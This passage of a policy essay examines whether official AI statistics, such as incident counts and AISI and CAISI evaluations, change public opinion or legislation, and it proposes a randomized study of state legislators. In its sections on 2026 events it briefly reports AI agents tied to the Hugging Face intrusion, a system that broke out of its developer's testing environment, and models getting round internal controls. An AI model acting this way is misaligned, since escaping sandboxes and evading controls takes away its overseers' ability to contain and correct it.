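The evidence that hygiene grades reduce illness has also weakened. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that grades in Los Angeles had reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen without them. Similarly, if a government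 began publishing an AI statistic after an unusually bad year for incidents, a later fall in incidents could be wrongly credited to the statistic.

Disclosure can also do harm. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, partly to help patients choose a good hospital. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that doctors and hospitals had responded by avoiding very ill patients. Costs rose and patients' health got worse overall, particularly among the sickest. If an AI office published incident counts by company, a developer could improve its ranking by monitoring its agents less closely.

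This leaves AI statisticians with a difficult choice about whether to publish names. Factory reports and hygiene grades put pressure on businesses by naming them, but California's law requires anonymised summaries, and AISI left the names out of its Trends Report. Anonymous totals can inform a government, but they can't help a bank choose a safer model or an investor punish a careless developer. CAISI's evaluations of named Chinese models are more likely to affect what businesses buy, partly because CAISI does the testing itself rather than relying on the developer's account.

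### What figures do to public opinion

Official figures can change people's beliefs quite easily, at least for a while. In 2022, Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber published an experiment on inflation with about 20,000 Americans. Telling people just the Federal Reserve's inflation target changed the inflation they expected by about as much as giving them its full policy statement. A newspaper article about the same policy meeting had about half the effect. The effects largely faded within six months.

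A quarterly release could in principle remind people of the figure before they forget it. But most people will scroll past it, unlike participants in an experiment, who have to read it.

Correcting a belief doesn't necessarily change an opinion. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin found in seven experiments that telling Americans the true size of the immigrant population did little to change their attitudes toward immigration. When Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal gave people five facts, including some about immigrants' characteristics, attitudes improved, and the improvement lasted at least a month. Richer information may work better than a single total, so an incident count might have more effect if it came with short accounts of the incidents.

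Experiments on AI have mostly used news stories and forecasts rather than official figures. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans different forecasts of when AI would transform the economy. Earlier dates made people somewhat more anxious about jobs but hardly changed which policies they supported.

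*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a weaker design, surveying the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 before and after they heard about the dangers of advanced AI. People who go to such a talk are probably more open to its argument than most. The survey also had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from other influences, such as a wish to please the speaker.

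None of these AI experiments tested a regular public statistic. Someone could test one cheaply by showing AISI's estimate for cyber tasks to a random half of a survey panel, then asking the whole panel the same questions a day, a month and six months later.

### CAISI, AISI and the decisions of 2026

In 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI played only a minor role, according to Transformer. Its then-director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the Anthropic model's capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes the real contest as one between people with influence over the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, former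 AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

If this account is right, the government's own experts were available but nobody had to listen to them, so a lack of test results was not the main obstacle. Something similar happened in the American cities that ran trials and then ignored the results.

But the case is weak evidence about published statistics, because CAISI's findings on these models were private, and that June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing assessments. Ministers can ignore a private briefing without being challenged, but if a figure is public, journalists and opponents can ask why they ignored it. It is also unclear from the case what CAISI's findings implied, so the White House may have overruled them, or they may have been compatible with several decisions. And the account relies partly on unnamed sources, who may not know everything that influenced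 the president.

AISI appears to have more influence. Transformer reports that AISI contributes to regulation, and its testing shares most of the features of the session in Brazil. AISI finds a specific weakness and tells the developer, which can fix it and already routinely tests models before release.

Little of that influence comes from statistics, though. A developer can act on a report that a certain prompt defeats its safeguards, but it can't do much with a doubling time. Transformer also describes AISI's connections more than decisions that AISI changed. AISI differs from CAISI in its budget, staff and place in government, so comparing the two can't show which of these matters most, let alone that AISI has more influence because it published a Trends Report.

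### Laws after incidents

The reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion looks like evidence that politicians respond more to stories than to statistics. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, and on 23 July six members of the House, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) includes a statement from each of them. Erin Houchin, a Republican, pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. None of the six gave a figure for computing power, capability or incidents.

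However, the intrusion can't have inspired the bill, because the sponsors took most of it from a draft that came out about seven weeks before the bill and more than a month before the attack. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving that draft. The deadline for reporting incidents shrank from 15 days in the draft to 72 hours in the bill. The intrusion may have prompted that change, or the sponsors may have already settled on it.

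The incident seems at most to have helped with timing and attention, and the bill still stalled in committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that change sometimes comes in short bursts of legislation after long quiet periods. On that view, a statistic might matter most if it is already available when a burst comes. A legislator choosing between 15 days and 72 hours in July would have benefited from knowing how long developers usually take to discover an incident.

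After the summer's incidents, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. This is less of a reversal than the "surprising 180" Engadget called it, because the bill OpenAI opposed in 2024 was a stricter predecessor that Governor Newsom vetoed. OpenAI also wanted stronger cyber security throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting round internal controls.

The incidents probably influenced the request, since OpenAI asked for monitoring of almost exactly the kind of behaviour that had embarrassed it. It may also have wanted to shape a law that was likely to change anyway, or to bind competitors to precautions it already planned to take. It suggested that state laws could form the basis of a national standard.

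Neither case allows a comparison between the effects of an incident and a statistic, because no official count existed. SB 53's count would probably have missed the intrusion anyway. Lawmakers also didn't always need an incident to consider a change. According to Transformer, awareness of cyber risks and the chaotic response to Mythos led some lawmakers to discuss giving CAISI a stronger role. They were responding partly to what a model could do, before anybody could count the harm.

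### A study that could tell

A researcher could test whether figures matter by separating them from everything that usually comes with them. America's 7,386 state legislators would make a suitable sample. The researcher would divide them at random into four groups of about 1,850:

| | No official figures | Official figures every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| **No proposal** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Briefing on a specific proposal** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

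The proposal should be cheap and uncontroversial, like the tax letter. For example, it could require state agencies to test AI agents before connecting them to government computers. The main outcome would be whether a legislator sponsored or supported such a measure within two years. Comparing groups 2 and 4 with groups 1 and 3 would show the effect of the figures. Comparing group 4 with group 3 would test whether evidence adds anything to a recommendation, a question the Brazilian experiment left open.

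The sample is large enough to detect a fairly small effect. With n legislators on each side of a comparison and a base rate p, the smallest difference that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

If 10% of legislators would support the measure without seeing the figures, a sample of 3,693 could detect a change in support of about 2 percentage points. To tell whether the figures work better with a briefing than on their own, the difference would have to be about 4 points.

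The study should also test what legislators know after three months and again after a year. If they learned the figures but acted no differently, a lack of information wasn't holding them back. For *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers’ use of research evidence*, Long, Green and colleagues surveyed 80 congressional staff about how they use research, and researchers could adapt those questions for state legislators. Researchers who don't know which group each legislator is in could then search bills and speeches for the figures.

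Legislators talk to each other, so some in group 1 would hear the figures from colleagues, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The researcher could avoid much of this by assigning whole chambers to groups, but the United States has only 99 state legislative chambers, so the study could then detect only large effects. The researcher should also report the results separately for each party, in case the figures persuade one and put off the other.

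Once an official series existed, its releases would provide a second test. Forecasters could predict each figure, and researchers could measure the surprise, which is the gap between the forecast and the published number. If the statistics affect decisions, larger surprises should lead to more questions in Parliament, more bills or more spending on security. Release dates would need to be fixed, because an office might otherwise publish more often after an incident, and researchers couldn't tell whether politicians were responding to the figure or to the incident. Five years of quarterly releases would give only 20 surprises, so this test would detect only a strong effect.
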